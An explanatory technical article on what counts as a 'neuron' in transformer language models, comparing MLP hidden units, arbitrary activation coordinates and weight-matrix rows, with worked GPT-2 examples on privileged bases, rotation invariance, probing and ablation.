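# What counts as a neuron in a transformer

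## Activations, coordinates and bases in a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer turns text into lists of numbers and transforms those lists, layer by layer, into a prediction of the next word or word fragment. Researchers trying to explain how a trained transformer makes its predictions often start from its neurons, but they disagree about which of the numbers count as neurons, so two papers about "neurons" can report measurements of different things.

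Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about a hundred neurons are enough to control whether a model continues a sentence with a singular or a plural verb. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?*, compared a mathematics model with a model that also takes images. Of the 6,312 neurons that mattered to either model during multi-step reasoning, the two shared 4,703, and the shared ones were concentrated in the "key" matrices of the attention layers. Arora and colleagues count only the hidden units of the MLP layers as neurons, so by their definition the key matrices contain none.

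### One token through one block

The candidates are easiest to see in a small model. GPT-2 small is the smallest of the GPT-2 language models that OpenAI released in 2019, and Neel Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, gives its dimensions: 12 blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. Take the text "The Eiffel Tower is in" and follow its last token, "in". (A token is the word or word fragment that the model handles as one item.)

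A lookup table assigns each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary a learned vector of 768 numbers, called the token's embedding. The model adds a second vector of the same width that depends only on the token's position in the text. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total to which every later layer adds its output. Each position has its own residual stream, which is always 768 numbers wide. An activation is any number or vector that the network computes while processing an input. Weights are the learned numbers in the tables and matrices, and they stay the same from one input to the next.

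The attention layer moves information between positions. It works on a copy of the residual stream that a step called LayerNorm has brought to a standard mean and size. Twelve attention heads run in parallel. Each head multiplies the copy by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value, each 64 numbers wide. It takes the dot product of the query at "in" with the key at every position up to and including "in", and converts the results into positive weights that sum to one. It uses those weights to average the value vectors at the same positions into a mixed value, also 64 numbers wide. Another matrix maps each head's mixed value to 768 numbers, the layer sums the 12 results, and the model adds this attention output to the residual stream. In Nanda's illustration, such a head carries the information that the tower stands in Paris from the position of "Tower" to the position of "in",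 where the model uses it to predict "Paris".

The MLP layer moves nothing between positions. After another LayerNorm, a matrix W_in maps the 768 numbers up to 3,072. The layer then applies GELU, a curve that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero. GELU is an elementwise nonlinearity: each of the 3,072 results depends on the one number in the same place and on no other. These results are the MLP activations. A second matrix, W_out, maps them back down to the 768 numbers of the MLP output. With the constant terms left out, as in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026), the whole layer is

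a = GELU(x W_in), m = a W_out

where x is the normalised residual stream, a the vector of MLP activations and m the MLP output. The second product is a sum of 3,072 separate contributions, since hidden unit j adds its activation a_j times row j of W_out. The model adds m to the residual stream, and the new total is the output of the block and the input to the next one. (Many newer models use a gated MLP, whose hidden values are products of two projections of the input.)

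### Counting the candidates

| Activation at one position, in one block | Width | Elementwise nonlinearity |
|---|---|---|
| Queries, 12 heads of 64 | 768 | none |
| Keys, 12 heads of 64 | 768 | none |
| Values, 12 heads of 64 | 768 | none |
| Mixed values, 12 heads of 64 | 768 | none |
| Attention output | 768 | none |
| MLP values before GELU | 3,072 | goes into GELU |
| MLP activations | 3,072 | comes out of GELU |
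| MLP output | 768 | none |
| Block output (residual stream) | 768 | none |
| Total | 11,520 | |

On the narrow definition, a neuron is one hidden unit of an MLP layer, read after the nonlinearity, so GPT-2 small has 12 × 3,072 = 36,864 neurons. On the broad definition, a neuron is any single entry of any activation vector. The nine vectors in the table then give 12 × 11,520 = 138,240 neurons, almost four times as many. The larger figure also depends on which activations are counted, since it leaves out the initial embedding, the normalised copies that LayerNorm produces and the attention weights.

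*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) and the survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) use the narrow definition of "neuron", while *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) uses the word for a single dimension of any component's output.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, instead define a neuron as a single row or column of a parameter matrix, as do Cui and colleagues. This definition does not settle how many neurons a matrix contains. W_in has 768 rows and 3,072 columns. Each column belongs to one hidden unit and each row to one entry of the input vector, so removing a column is quite different from removing a row.

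The choice affects any result given as a percentage. Chen and colleagues estimate that around 0.3% of a model's neurons matter for every language they tested. In GPT-2 small, 0.3% would be about 111 units on the narrow count and about 415 on the broad one.

### Coordinates, bases and rotations

Whether it makes sense to count a vector's entries depends on how the vector relates to the list of numbers that describes it.

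Suppose an arrow on a sheet of paper runs three centimetres to the right and four centimetres up. Along axes parallel to the edges of the sheet, its coordinates are 3 and 4, and its length is 5. If the two axes turn together until the first points along the arrow, the coordinates become 5 and 0, but the arrow stays the same. A basis is a set of axes that suffices to describe every vector in a space, and a coordinate is one of the numbers in that description. A rotation is a change to new perpendicular axes that preserves all lengths and angles. The same ideas apply in 768 dimensions, where the standard basis is the one in which the computer happens to store the numbers.

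A large value in coordinate 212 of an activation therefore depends on both the arrow and the axes. For several of the vectors in the table, only the arrow affects what the model does. Attention weights in GPT-2 depend on the queries and keys only through their dot products, and a dot product depends only on the lengths of two vectors and the angle between them. If an engineer edited the matrices that produce one head's queries and keys so as to rotate them all in the same way, every stored query coordinate in that head might change, but the model would write the same text, rounding errors aside.

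Adjusting the weights cannot generally compensate for a rotation of the MLP activations, because GELU acts on each stored coordinate separately. Researchers call a basis privileged when the architecture singles it out in this way.

### Features, and units that mix them

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. Nanda's examples include "this text is Python code" and "this token is the final token in the phrase 'Eiffel Tower'". A stricter definition is hard to give. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah (2022) considers defining a feature as any function of the input, but objects that a detector for "car and cat" would then be as good a feature as a detector for cars. One of his alternatives is that features are whatever a network would ideally dedicate a neuron to if it had enough neurons. This captures the intuition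 well, but it is awkward for deciding what a neuron is, because it defines features in terms of neurons.

Most work in the field assumes that features correspond to directions in the space of activations. Suppose the direction of the arrow on the sheet of paper stands for "this noun is plural". A later layer can recover the feature's strength by projecting onto that direction, which means taking 0.6 times the first coordinate plus 0.8 times the second. For the arrow above, this gives 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. The feature depends on both coordinates, so neither represents it alone. Olah describes a word embedding with directions for singular and plural, male and female, and large and small, and one could rotate the embedding to make those directions the axes.

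A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one feature and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives examples of both from a study of language models by Wes Gurnee and coauthors. Some single neurons in the middle layers respond to Python code, while neurons in the early layers respond to apparently unrelated rare token sequences. The boundary is loose in practice. Nanda says he would probably still call a neuron monosemantic if it activated very strongly for one feature and slightly for several others.

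Superposition is the representation of more features than the activation space has dimensions. A plane has only two perpendicular directions, so three features have to share it, for instance at angles of 120 degrees. If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, projecting onto the direction of the second gives −0.5 instead of the correct 0. Such errors are called interference, and they do little harm when features are rare. If two features lie at opposite ends of a single axis and each occurs independently in 1% of inputs, they occur together in only 0.01%, so one dimension can represent both correctly in nearly all inputs. Nanda considers some superposition in the residual stream almost inevitable, given a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a width of 768.

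Superposition among a layer's neurons implies that some of them are polysemantic, but polysemantic neurons can exist without superposition. Suppose a two-dimensional space represents two features in perpendicular directions, each at 45 degrees to the coordinate axes. Each coordinate then responds to both features, and rotating the axes by 45 degrees would give each feature its own axis. No rotation can do that for three features in two dimensions, so finding a polysemantic neuron is not enough to establish whether better axes exist.

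### Ablation

A unit may respond to something without the model using that response, so researchers usually test for use by ablation. They replace the unit's activation with zero, or with its average over many inputs, then run the rest of the network and see what changes. Feucht and Bau describe a network that classifies photographs of scenes, in which zeroing a single unit that responded to snow lowered accuracy on the class "ski resort" by 9–10%.

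In an MLP layer, setting a_j to zero removes the contribution of row j of W_out from the MLP output and leaves the layer's other 3,071 contributions unchanged. But zero is not always a neutral value. If a unit's activation is usually near 2, later layers may respond to the unusual value as well as to the missing information. Arora and colleagues note this risk, and they define a circuit by replacing everything outside it with averages.

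Groups of units are much harder to test than single units. Sajjad and colleagues point out that searching all possible combinations is computationally intractable, and that the available shortcuts are approximations that may miss the right group. Even for pairs, the number to test depends on the definition of a neuron. GPT-2 small has about 680 million pairs of neurons on the narrow count and about 9.6 billion on the broad one.

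### Why the word caused less trouble in older networks

In a simple feed-forward network, a neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a nonlinearity to it. In Feucht and Bau's toy example, a neuron with weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 receives the inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, which gives a sum of 0.666. The nonlinearity is ReLU, which changes only negative numbers, replacing them with zero, so the neuron's activation is also 0.666. The next layer receives this number directly, with no other vector in between whose entries might also be called neurons.

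The word "neuron" is slightly ambiguous in convolutional networks. Such a network slides a learned filter across the image to produce a map of responses. Some researchers call the filter and its map one neuron, while others call the map a channel and reserve "neuron" for a single position within it. They disagree about how much of the image one neuron covers, but both use the word for values that have just passed through a ReLU because, as Nanda observes, every activation space in a convolutional network directly follows one.

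Only some of the vectors in a transformer are inputs or outputs of an elementwise nonlinearity. In a GPT-2 block, two of the nine are, the MLP values before and after GELU. The other seven have 64,512 coordinates in total across the 12 blocks. Sajjad and colleagues count coordinates like these as neurons. Nanda rejects this usage, writing that "there's no such thing as a residual stream neuron", and says the same of query, key and value neurons.

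## The broad definition: any coordinate of any activation

Sajjad and colleagues define a neuron as "the output of a single dimension from any neural network component". By this definition, each block of BERT base, a 12-block transformer, outputs 768 neurons at every position, and each attention head outputs 64. They list "feature", "unit" and "expert" as other names for a neuron, so "feature" in this literature often means a coordinate rather than a property of the input.

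The usage began with LSTMs rather than transformers. An LSTM reads a sentence one word at a time and carries a hidden state forward. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues, 2018) studied translation and language models built from LSTMs, and called each dimension of the hidden state a neuron. An LSTM computes each entry of its hidden state by passing one number through a nonlinearity and multiplying the result by another number, so the architecture singles out these coordinates.

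Two years later, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) applied the same word to transformers in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*. In a footnote, they count each dimension of a vector as a neuron, however complicated the computation that produces it, and give a transformer block as an example. But no elementwise nonlinearity acts on a block's output, so its coordinates lack the property that made an LSTM's coordinates special. MIB, a more recent benchmark for methods that locate circuits, also uses the broad definition.

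### The case for counting everything

The definition is most useful for comparing architectures. Durrani and colleagues wanted to know whether different models store grammatical information in few places or many. One of their four models, ELMo, is a recurrent network, so a definition tied to a transformer's MLP layers would have excluded it. Counting coordinates let them run one procedure on all four models, with 3,072 neurons in ELMo, 7,168 in a transformer version of ELMo, and 9,984 each in BERT and XLNet. They found that XLNet kept different grammatical properties in more separate sets of neurons, while BERT spread each property more widely.

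The broad definition also doesn't require researchers to assume where a model stores information. A researcher who records only MLP activations cannot discover that a property is easier to read from an attention head.

Researchers can read or overwrite any coordinate, whatever produced it. Dalvi and colleagues found a neuron in one of the LSTM translation models that had large positive values on present-tense verbs such as "supports" and large negative values on past-tense verbs such as "misappropriated". In preliminary experiments, they controlled whether the translation was in the present or past tense by changing the values of verb-tense neurons.

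### Ranking coordinates with a classifier

The standard method is to take a property that people have already labelled, such as part of speech, and look for the coordinates from which a simple classifier can predict it. Durrani and colleagues applied this method to BERT in five steps.

1. They ran BERT on the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text with a part-of-speech label on every word. For each word they recorded 13 vectors of 768 numbers, one from the embedding layer and one from each block, and joined them into a single list of 9,984.
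2. They trained a linear classifier, or probe, to predict the label from that list. The probe has one weight for every pair of coordinate and label.
3. For each label they sorted the coordinates by the absolute size of their weights and took the few at the top that made up a small share of the total. Raising that share step by step, and merging the lists for all the labels, produced one ranking of all 9,984 coordinates.
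4. They set all but the top 20% of the probe's inputs to zero and measured its accuracy on new text. They did the same with a random 20% and with the bottom 20%.
5. They retrained the probe on the top coordinates alone, adding 1% at a time until its accuracy came within half a point of the original.

The training in step 2 minimises

L(θ) = −Σ log P(correct label) + λ₁‖θ‖₁ + λ₂‖θ‖₂²

where θ stands for the weights. The first term is large when the probe gives the correct labels low probability. The second, the L1 penalty, adds up the absolute values of the weights and tends to push many of them to zero. The third, the L2 penalty, adds up their squares and tends to share weight among coordinates that rise and fall together.

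The probe labelled 96.04% of words correctly when it used all its inputs. It scored 90.16% with the top 20% of them, 28.45% with a random 20% and 16.86% with the bottom 20%. When retrained on 400 coordinates (4% of the total), it scored 95.86%.

Durrani and colleagues zeroed the probe's inputs and did not change BERT itself, so these figures describe the probe. They measure what someone could read from BERT's activations.

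The gap between top and bottom coordinates also looks wider than it is, because a fixed probe cannot adapt to the loss of its inputs. Dalvi and colleagues tested both fixed and retrained probes on an English translation model. With the probe fixed, the top 10% of coordinates gave 69.8% accuracy and the bottom 10% gave 15.8%. With retraining, the figures were 89.1% and 80.6%. Most of the information was also available in the low-ranked coordinates, but the original probe had put little weight on them.

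A probe can also reach high accuracy by recognising words. In the same data, giving each word its most frequent label was right 91.6% of the time, compared with 93.5% for the full probe. Durrani and colleagues therefore trained a second probe on a control task, in which each word had an arbitrary label that a probe could learn only by memorising. Accuracy on the real task exceeded accuracy on the control task by 14.45 points with all of BERT's coordinates and by 31.68 points with the best 400, which suggests that the smaller probe memorised less.

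The ranking made much less difference for syntax. When the labels described each word's role in the structure of the sentence, the top 20% of BERT's coordinates scored 75.13% and a random 20% scored 71.11%. Durrani and colleagues conclude that information about complex properties is spread redundantly across the network.

### Where the axes enter

If the probe is trained to the optimum with only an L2 penalty, rotating the activations beforehand gives the same classifier, described along different axes. If z is a word's activation vector, w is the weight vector for one label and R is the rotation, the new activation is Rz. The weights Rw then give every word the same score as before, because (Rw)·(Rz) = w·z. They also have the same L2 penalty, because rotation preserves lengths.

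The L1 penalty does change when the axes turn. The "plural" direction on the sheet of paper has weights 0.6 and 0.8, whose squares add up to 1 and whose absolute values add up to 1.4. If the axes turn until the first lies along the direction, the weights become 1 and 0, and both sums equal 1. In 768 dimensions, the absolute values of a direction of length 1 can add up to anything from 1 to about 27.7 (the square root of 768), depending only on the axes. An L1 penalty therefore favours classifiers that line up with the stored coordinates.

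Ranking depends on the axes even without an L1 penalty. On the original axes of the sheet, the second coordinate has 57% of the total weight and the first has 43%, so "plural" has two neurons. On the turned axes, "plural" has one neuron, although the classifier makes the same predictions.

The comparison with random coordinates cannot show whether BERT's stored axes are special, because on any set of axes the coordinates with the largest weights will usually preserve a probe's output better than coordinates drawn at random. A better control would be to rotate the activations at random, repeat the whole procedure and check whether the probe then needs more than 400 coordinates.

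The choice of penalty also affects the ranking, and accuracy is a poor guide to that choice. In Dalvi and colleagues' tests on English parts of speech, with the L1 setting fixed at 0.00001, raising the L2 setting from zero to 0.0001 lowered accuracy only from 93.41% to 93.37%. Sajjad and colleagues describe earlier studies that used L1 alone and selected a few specialised neurons, and others that used L2 alone and selected groups of neurons. The number of neurons a property seems to have therefore depends partly on the penalty.

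The ranking also depends on scale. A coordinate whose values are ten times as large needs only a tenth of the weight to have the same effect, so it ranks lower. This is a practical problem in transformers, where the spread of values differs widely between layers and a few residual stream coordinates can be far larger than the rest. Sajjad and colleagues recommend giving every coordinate the same mean and spread before training, which corrects the scale but doesn't change the choice of axes.

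Dependence on the axes is a minor problem for an LSTM's hidden state or a transformer's MLP activations, because the architecture fixes those axes. It is more serious for the residual stream, because rotating its axes would require little other change to the network. "The top 400 neurons" in the residual stream may therefore partly describe how the computer happens to store the numbers.

Dalvi and colleagues' second method bears more directly on this problem. They trained three LSTM translation models on different data and scored each coordinate by its highest correlation with any coordinate of another model. If the axes were arbitrary, we would have little reason to expect single coordinates of separately trained models to match closely. Zeroing the 50 best-matched coordinates, 2.5% of the total, lowered translation quality by 15–20 BLEU points, while zeroing the 50 worst-matched lowered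 it by about half a point. I think this is good evidence that individual coordinates are meaningful in LSTMs.

The evidence for transformers is weaker. Sajjad and colleagues cite a 2020 comparison by John Wu and coauthors, which found that different architectures can have similar representations overall while their individual neurons behave differently. Models that shared a space but not its axes would show this pattern, but different architectures could also differ for other reasons.

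### Encoded information and used information

A probe can find information that the model never uses. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, examined this problem in multilingual BERT, using 13 grammatical attributes, such as tense and gender, in nine languages. They compared three ways of ranking the 768 coordinates of a layer:

- Linear is the weight-based ranking described above.
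- Gaussian repeatedly adds the coordinate that most improves a classifier that assumes bell-shaped values.
- Probeless, their own method, trains no classifier. It averages the activations for each value of an attribute (past and present, say) and ranks coordinates by how far the averages differ.

Antverg and Belinkov's first objection is that researchers often use the same probe to produce a ranking and to grade it, so a good score may reflect a good probe and a poor ranking. When they paired each ranking with different probes, only about half of the 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer showed the expected pattern, in which every ranking did better than a random order and every reversed ranking did worse. In some of the others, the Gaussian probe did better with a random or even a reversed ranking than the linear probe did with its own top coordinates.

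To distinguish information the model uses from information it only encodes, they changed the top-ranked coordinates of a word's activation partway through the model, ran the remaining layers and checked the output word. An intervention on tense succeeded if "makes" became "made" and failed if it became "prepared".

Setting coordinates to zero achieved very little. In most cases, zeroing about 400 of the 768 coordinates in layer 2 had no effect on the output. The model could see each word it had to predict, which may have made its output unusually hard to disrupt. Shifting coordinates towards their average for the other value of the attribute worked much better. For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting 50 coordinates chosen by Probeless changed the gender but kept the word in 37% of predictions, with an overall error rate of 49%. Zeroing 50 coordinates from the same ranking did so in 0% of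 predictions, with an overall error rate of 1%.

The ranking that worked best for probing was outperformed at intervention. Gaussian picked the most informative small sets of coordinates for a probe, but for English tense in layer 2, its intervention success rate reached 26% after shifting 150 coordinates, while Probeless reached 38% after shifting 30.

Defenders of the broad definition can accept all of this because the objections apply to probes, and a probe trained on MLP activations could just as easily find information that later layers do not use. In either case, the remedy is to intervene on the model. When Antverg and Belinkov did so, modifying a few dozen coordinates was often enough to change the intended attribute. Defenders can also point to consistency across languages. In layer 7, the top 100 coordinates for grammatical number in Spanish and the top 100 in French had 70 in common,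 compared with 13 expected by chance.

But neither result shows that the stored axes are better than others. The difference between the average activations for masculine and feminine words is a vector that doesn't depend on the choice of axes. If the vectors for grammatical number in Spanish and French point in similar directions, their largest entries will tend to coincide whichever axes are used.

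### Expert units

Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2020), in *Finding Experts in Transformer Models*, treated each coordinate as a classifier, without training a probe. They assembled 1,641 concepts, most of them word senses, such as "chair" meaning a seat and "chair" meaning a professorship. Each concept had between 100 and 1,000 sentences that contained it and a similar number that didn't. For each sentence, they took a coordinate's highest value at any token. They then ranked the sentences by that value and computed average precision, which is 1 if all the sentences with the concept come first. An expert unit is a coordinate with high average precision for some concept.

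The candidates come from the outputs of four linear layers in each block: the one that produces queries, keys and values, the one that projects the attention results back to the width of the residual stream, and the two matrices of the MLP. GPT-2 Large has 36 blocks and a width of 1,280, so there are 36 × 9 × 1,280 = 414,720 units. These exclude the residual stream and include the MLP's hidden values before GELU instead of after.

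In GPT-2 Large, the first MLP matrix had units with an average precision of at least 0.95 for about 3.5 times as many concepts as the query, key and value layer, and for more than ten times as many as the projection layers that write back to the residual stream. A layer with more outputs has more chances to contain such a unit, which explains part of the difference. But the first MLP matrix has only four times as many outputs as each projection layer, which cannot explain a tenfold difference. The query, key and value layer had such units for roughly three times as many concepts as the projection layers, and it also has three times as many outputs, so its units may be no better individually.

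This result supports searching broadly, since Suau and colleagues did not assume in advance that the MLP would have the most experts. But it weakens the case for treating every coordinate as an equally good unit, because experts were rare in the vectors that GPT-2 adds to the residual stream.

Suau and colleagues also tested whether expert units affect what the model writes, by fixing them at their typical value for a concept. With 60 units for "bird" fixed, GPT-2 Large continued "Once upon a time" with an invasion of house sparrows. With 200 fixed, or 0.048% of the total, it ended up repeating the word "bird". These are sample texts, not a measured success rate, but they suggest that a very small share of the units can steer the model.

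### Rows and columns of weight matrices

Another variant counts weights instead of activations. *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) counts every row or column of a parameter matrix as a neuron, as Chen and colleagues and Cui and colleagues do. The paper measures a neuron's importance for a text by setting the neuron's weights to zero and computing the length of the resulting change in the layer's output. It classifies a neuron as specific to a language if the neuron's importance exceeds a threshold on every text in a sample of that language.

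Zhao and colleagues switched off about 0.13% of the neurons in two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, and had them summarise news in French, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. Vicuna's average score fell from 26.6 to 0.37, and Mistral's from 25.8 to 0.21. Switching off the same number of random neurons left the scores almost unchanged, at 26.7 and 25.7.

The random control is weak because the method selects neurons for their large effect on a layer's output, and most random neurons have a small effect. A fairer comparison would use neurons with equally large effects in another language. A separate test gives better evidence of specificity. When Zhao and colleagues switched off language-specific neurons only in the early layers, which they associate with understanding the question, performance on a reading task stayed stable in English but fell by 14% in other languages.

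Percentages under this definition are hard to compare with those under other definitions, because it can count one hidden unit as three neurons. This happens in Vicuna and Mistral, whose gated MLPs have two matrices leading into the hidden layer ("gate" and "up") and one leading out ("down"). Zhao and colleagues point out that zeroing column k of the "up" matrix has the same effect as zeroing the k-th neuron of the "down" matrix, since both set hidden value k to zero. Zeroing column k of the "gate" matrix also sets it to zero.

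### Which definition recent work uses

Recent papers on language-specific neurons mostly look only in the MLP. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) searches feed-forward neurons (another name for MLP hidden units), and *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026) reviews earlier work largely in the same terms. But *NeuronMoE* (2026) describes a 2024 study that searched both attention and MLP layers, scoring units by average precision as Suau and colleagues did.

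Papers on safety neurons differ more sharply. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) defines a safety neuron as an MLP hidden unit whose contribution to the residual stream points strongly along a "refusal direction" associated with declining harmful requests. *SafeSeek* (2026) also places neurons within MLP layers. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) instead defines a neuron as a row of an attention layer's query, key or value matrix, or a column of its output matrix. Its safety neurons cannot overlap with those of *From Detection to Refusal*, even in the same model.

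The two kinds of unit can also have different functions. Only attention moves information between positions, so an MLP unit cannot compare one word of a request with another. *From Detection to Refusal* concludes that MLP neurons transform and stabilise safety signals already in the residual stream. Even if correct, that conclusion does not apply to the "safety neurons" of *Who Transfers Safety?*, which are all in attention layers.

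## The narrow definition: hidden units of the MLP

In a glossary, Nanda uses "neuron" only for a single hidden unit of an MLP layer, together with the weights into and out of it, and rejects the idea of a residual stream neuron. Under this narrow definition, the "safety neurons" that *Who Transfers Safety?* locates in attention layers are not neurons.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) argue for this restriction in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They call a basis privileged when some aspect of the architecture encourages features to align with its axes, and they see little sense in looking for neurons in a vector that has no such basis. Their argument depends on the MLP activations having a privileged basis and the residual stream lacking one.

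### Why the nonlinearity fixes the axes

If a layer has two hidden units and the values going into the nonlinearity are (1, −1), ReLU replaces the negative number with zero and returns (1, 0).

Rotating the vector (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives about (1.41, 0). ReLU leaves this unchanged because neither number is negative, so rotating back gives (1, −1), whereas applying ReLU without the rotation gives (1, 0).

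GPT-2's GELU is smoother than ReLU, but rotating its input and then reversing the rotation on its output also changes the result. Applied directly, GELU turns (1, −1) into about (0.84, −0.16). With a 45-degree rotation before it and the reverse rotation after it, the result is about (0.92, −0.92).

A function f commutes with a rotation R if f(zR) = f(z)R for every vector z. Doubling every entry of z commutes with all rotations, but ReLU and GELU do not.

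The weights of an MLP can undo a rotation of its hidden activations, but they generally can't produce one. *GaugeQuant* (2026) points out that the matrix after the hidden layer can cancel a rotation R, because aW_out = (aR)(RᵀW_out), where a is the activations and Rᵀ is the reverse rotation. But W_in acts before GELU, so in general, no change to W_in makes the activations come out rotated. The model would need an extra step to rotate them each time it ran.

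The nonlinearity can also lead training to align features with the axes. Suppose a layer has to keep positive evidence that a noun is plural and discard negative evidence, and has to do the same independently for past tense. If each feature has its own hidden unit, ReLU does this. If the features were rotated 45 degrees from the axes, the two units would apply ReLU to the sum and difference of the features, up to a constant factor. Whether the layer kept the evidence for "plural" would then depend on the evidence for past tense.

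### Rotating the residual stream

No elementwise nonlinearity acts on the residual stream. Layers read from it by multiplying it by a matrix, and write to it by adding a vector. Elhage and colleagues conclude that one could rotate the stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, without changing the model's behaviour. This account leaves normalisation aside.

1. Multiply the token and position embeddings by R. Each residual stream now starts as xR instead of x.
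2. Replace every matrix W that reads from the stream with RᵀW. This covers the query, key and value matrices, W_in, and the final matrix that produces the predictions. Each now computes xR·RᵀW = xW, exactly as before.
3. Replace every matrix W that writes to the stream with WR, and rotate any constant terms that the layers add. A layer that used to add m now adds mR.
4. The new total is xR + mR = (x + m)R, which is the old total rotated. The next layer can therefore start again from step 2.

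If a hidden unit has input weights 0.6 and 0.8, it receives 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 from the arrow with coordinates 3 and 4. The rotation changes both residual coordinates, to 5 and 0, and changes the weights to 1 and 0. The unit still receives 5, so its activation stays the same.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested this on a trained model, using a form of normalisation with no preferred axes. They drew a random rotation and multiplied it into every matrix that read from or wrote to the stream. The rotation made predictions very slightly worse on average, by much less than the variation between models trained from different random starting points. They also found that training still makes some residual coordinates distinctive, and they suspect that the optimiser, Adam, is the cause.

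The architecture offers no reason to examine coordinate 212 of the residual stream rather than some mixture of coordinates 212 and 213. A defender of the broad definition might reply that coordinate 212 has a definite role in the particular set of weights researchers study, but so does every other direction in the stream.

### Which changes each vector allows

Normalisation and attention complicate this, and the details differ between GPT-2 and newer models. The table lists the changes to each activation that an engineer can cancel by editing the weights.

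| Activation | Changes that leave the model's output the same | What the architecture singles out |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, with RMSNorm | any rotation, the same in every block | nothing |
| Residual stream, with LayerNorm | any rotation that preserves one direction | that direction |
| Values and mixed values | any invertible change within a head | the head |
| Queries and keys, GPT-2 | any invertible change within a head | the head |
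| Queries and keys, rotary encoding | rotation and scaling within each pair of coordinates | the pairs |
| MLP values before and after GELU | reordering | every axis |

Llama 3 and many other recent models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and so gives every vector the same length. Rotation preserves length, so rotating before or after this division gives the same result. *QuaRot* (2024) uses this fact to rotate language models without changing their output. The division also explains why the residual stream can be rotated but not transformed in every invertible way, since stretching one axis would change the lengths.

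RMSNorm usually also multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain, and this step does depend on the axes. With gains of 2 and 1, the vector (0.6, 0.8) becomes (1.2, 0.8). If we first rotate the axes so that the vector is (1, 0), then apply the gains and rotate back, we get (1.2, 1.6). *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the solution, which is to multiply the gains into the next matrix. RMSNorm then has no gains of its own, and the rotation works as before.

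*Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) applies a stricter standard, which requires the output of each normalisation step to change in the same way as its input. If the gains stay in place and all differ, only reorderings and sign flips of the coordinates meet this standard. The residual axes then look almost as special as those of the hidden layer. But moving the gains into the next matrix does not change what the model computes, so the residual axes' apparent status depends on how we divide the computation into steps.

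LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses, also subtracts the mean of a vector's entries. This removes the vector's component along the all-ones direction, in which every coordinate is equal. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024) explains that the resulting vectors are all perpendicular to that direction. A rotation that moved the all-ones direction would change what LayerNorm removes, so in GPT-2 small only the other 767 dimensions can rotate freely.

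This exception does little to support the broad definition, because the all-ones direction is not a coordinate axis. It makes the same angle with all 768 axes, so it doesn't single out any of them. *SliceGPT* (2024) eliminates the exception by absorbing the mean subtraction into neighbouring matrices, which turns a LayerNorm model into an equivalent RMSNorm model. It then uses a different rotation in each block, which requires adding a matrix to the residual connection to convert one block's axes into the next's.

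**Values.** Multiplying a head's value matrix by any invertible matrix M and its output matrix by the inverse of M doesn't change the head's output, because the averaging across positions between them does not mix the coordinates. M can stretch and shear as well as rotate. In Nanda's simplest example, every entry of one matrix doubles and every entry of the other halves. But M cannot mix the values of different heads, because each head has its own attention weights. The architecture therefore makes each head a distinct unit but leaves the 64 coordinates inside it arbitrary.

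The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) describes a similar freedom for queries and keys, where a change to one cancels the opposite change to the other. Many newer models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which restricts this freedom. RoPE groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different rate for each pair. The dot product of a query and a key therefore depends on the distance between their tokens.

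A change to the queries and keys now has to cancel despite the rotation applied between them. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) proves that, apart from reordering whole heads, the only changes that cancel are rotations and scalings within each pair of coordinates. The proof assumes that the weight matrices have full rank and that no two heads compute the same attention, which holds for almost all possible weights. In a head of width 64, such a change has 64 free numbers, compared with 4,096 for an arbitrary matrix.

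The claim that queries and keys have no privileged basis therefore needs qualifying for models with RoPE. RoPE singles out pairs of coordinates, which gives researchers some reason to study each pair as a unit, but it doesn't distinguish either coordinate in a pair from a mixture of the two. According to Nanda, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX apply RoPE to only the first quarter of the coordinates, so the other three quarters can still mix freely with one another, as in GPT-2.

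These freedoms can distort measurements. Multiplying a head's query weights by 10 and dividing its key weights by 10 leaves the output unchanged, even with RoPE. But the gradients, which measure how sensitive the model's error is to each weight, become ten times smaller for the query weights and ten times larger for the key weights. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) notes that a ranking of heads by gradient size can therefore change even when the model's behaviour does not.

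Swapping two columns of W_in and the matching rows of W_out leaves the MLP output unchanged, because the layer adds up the same contributions in a different order. *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) also mentions scaling for MLPs with ReLU. Doubling a unit's total input and halving its output weights leaves the MLP output unchanged, because ReLU(2z) = 2 ReLU(z) for every z.

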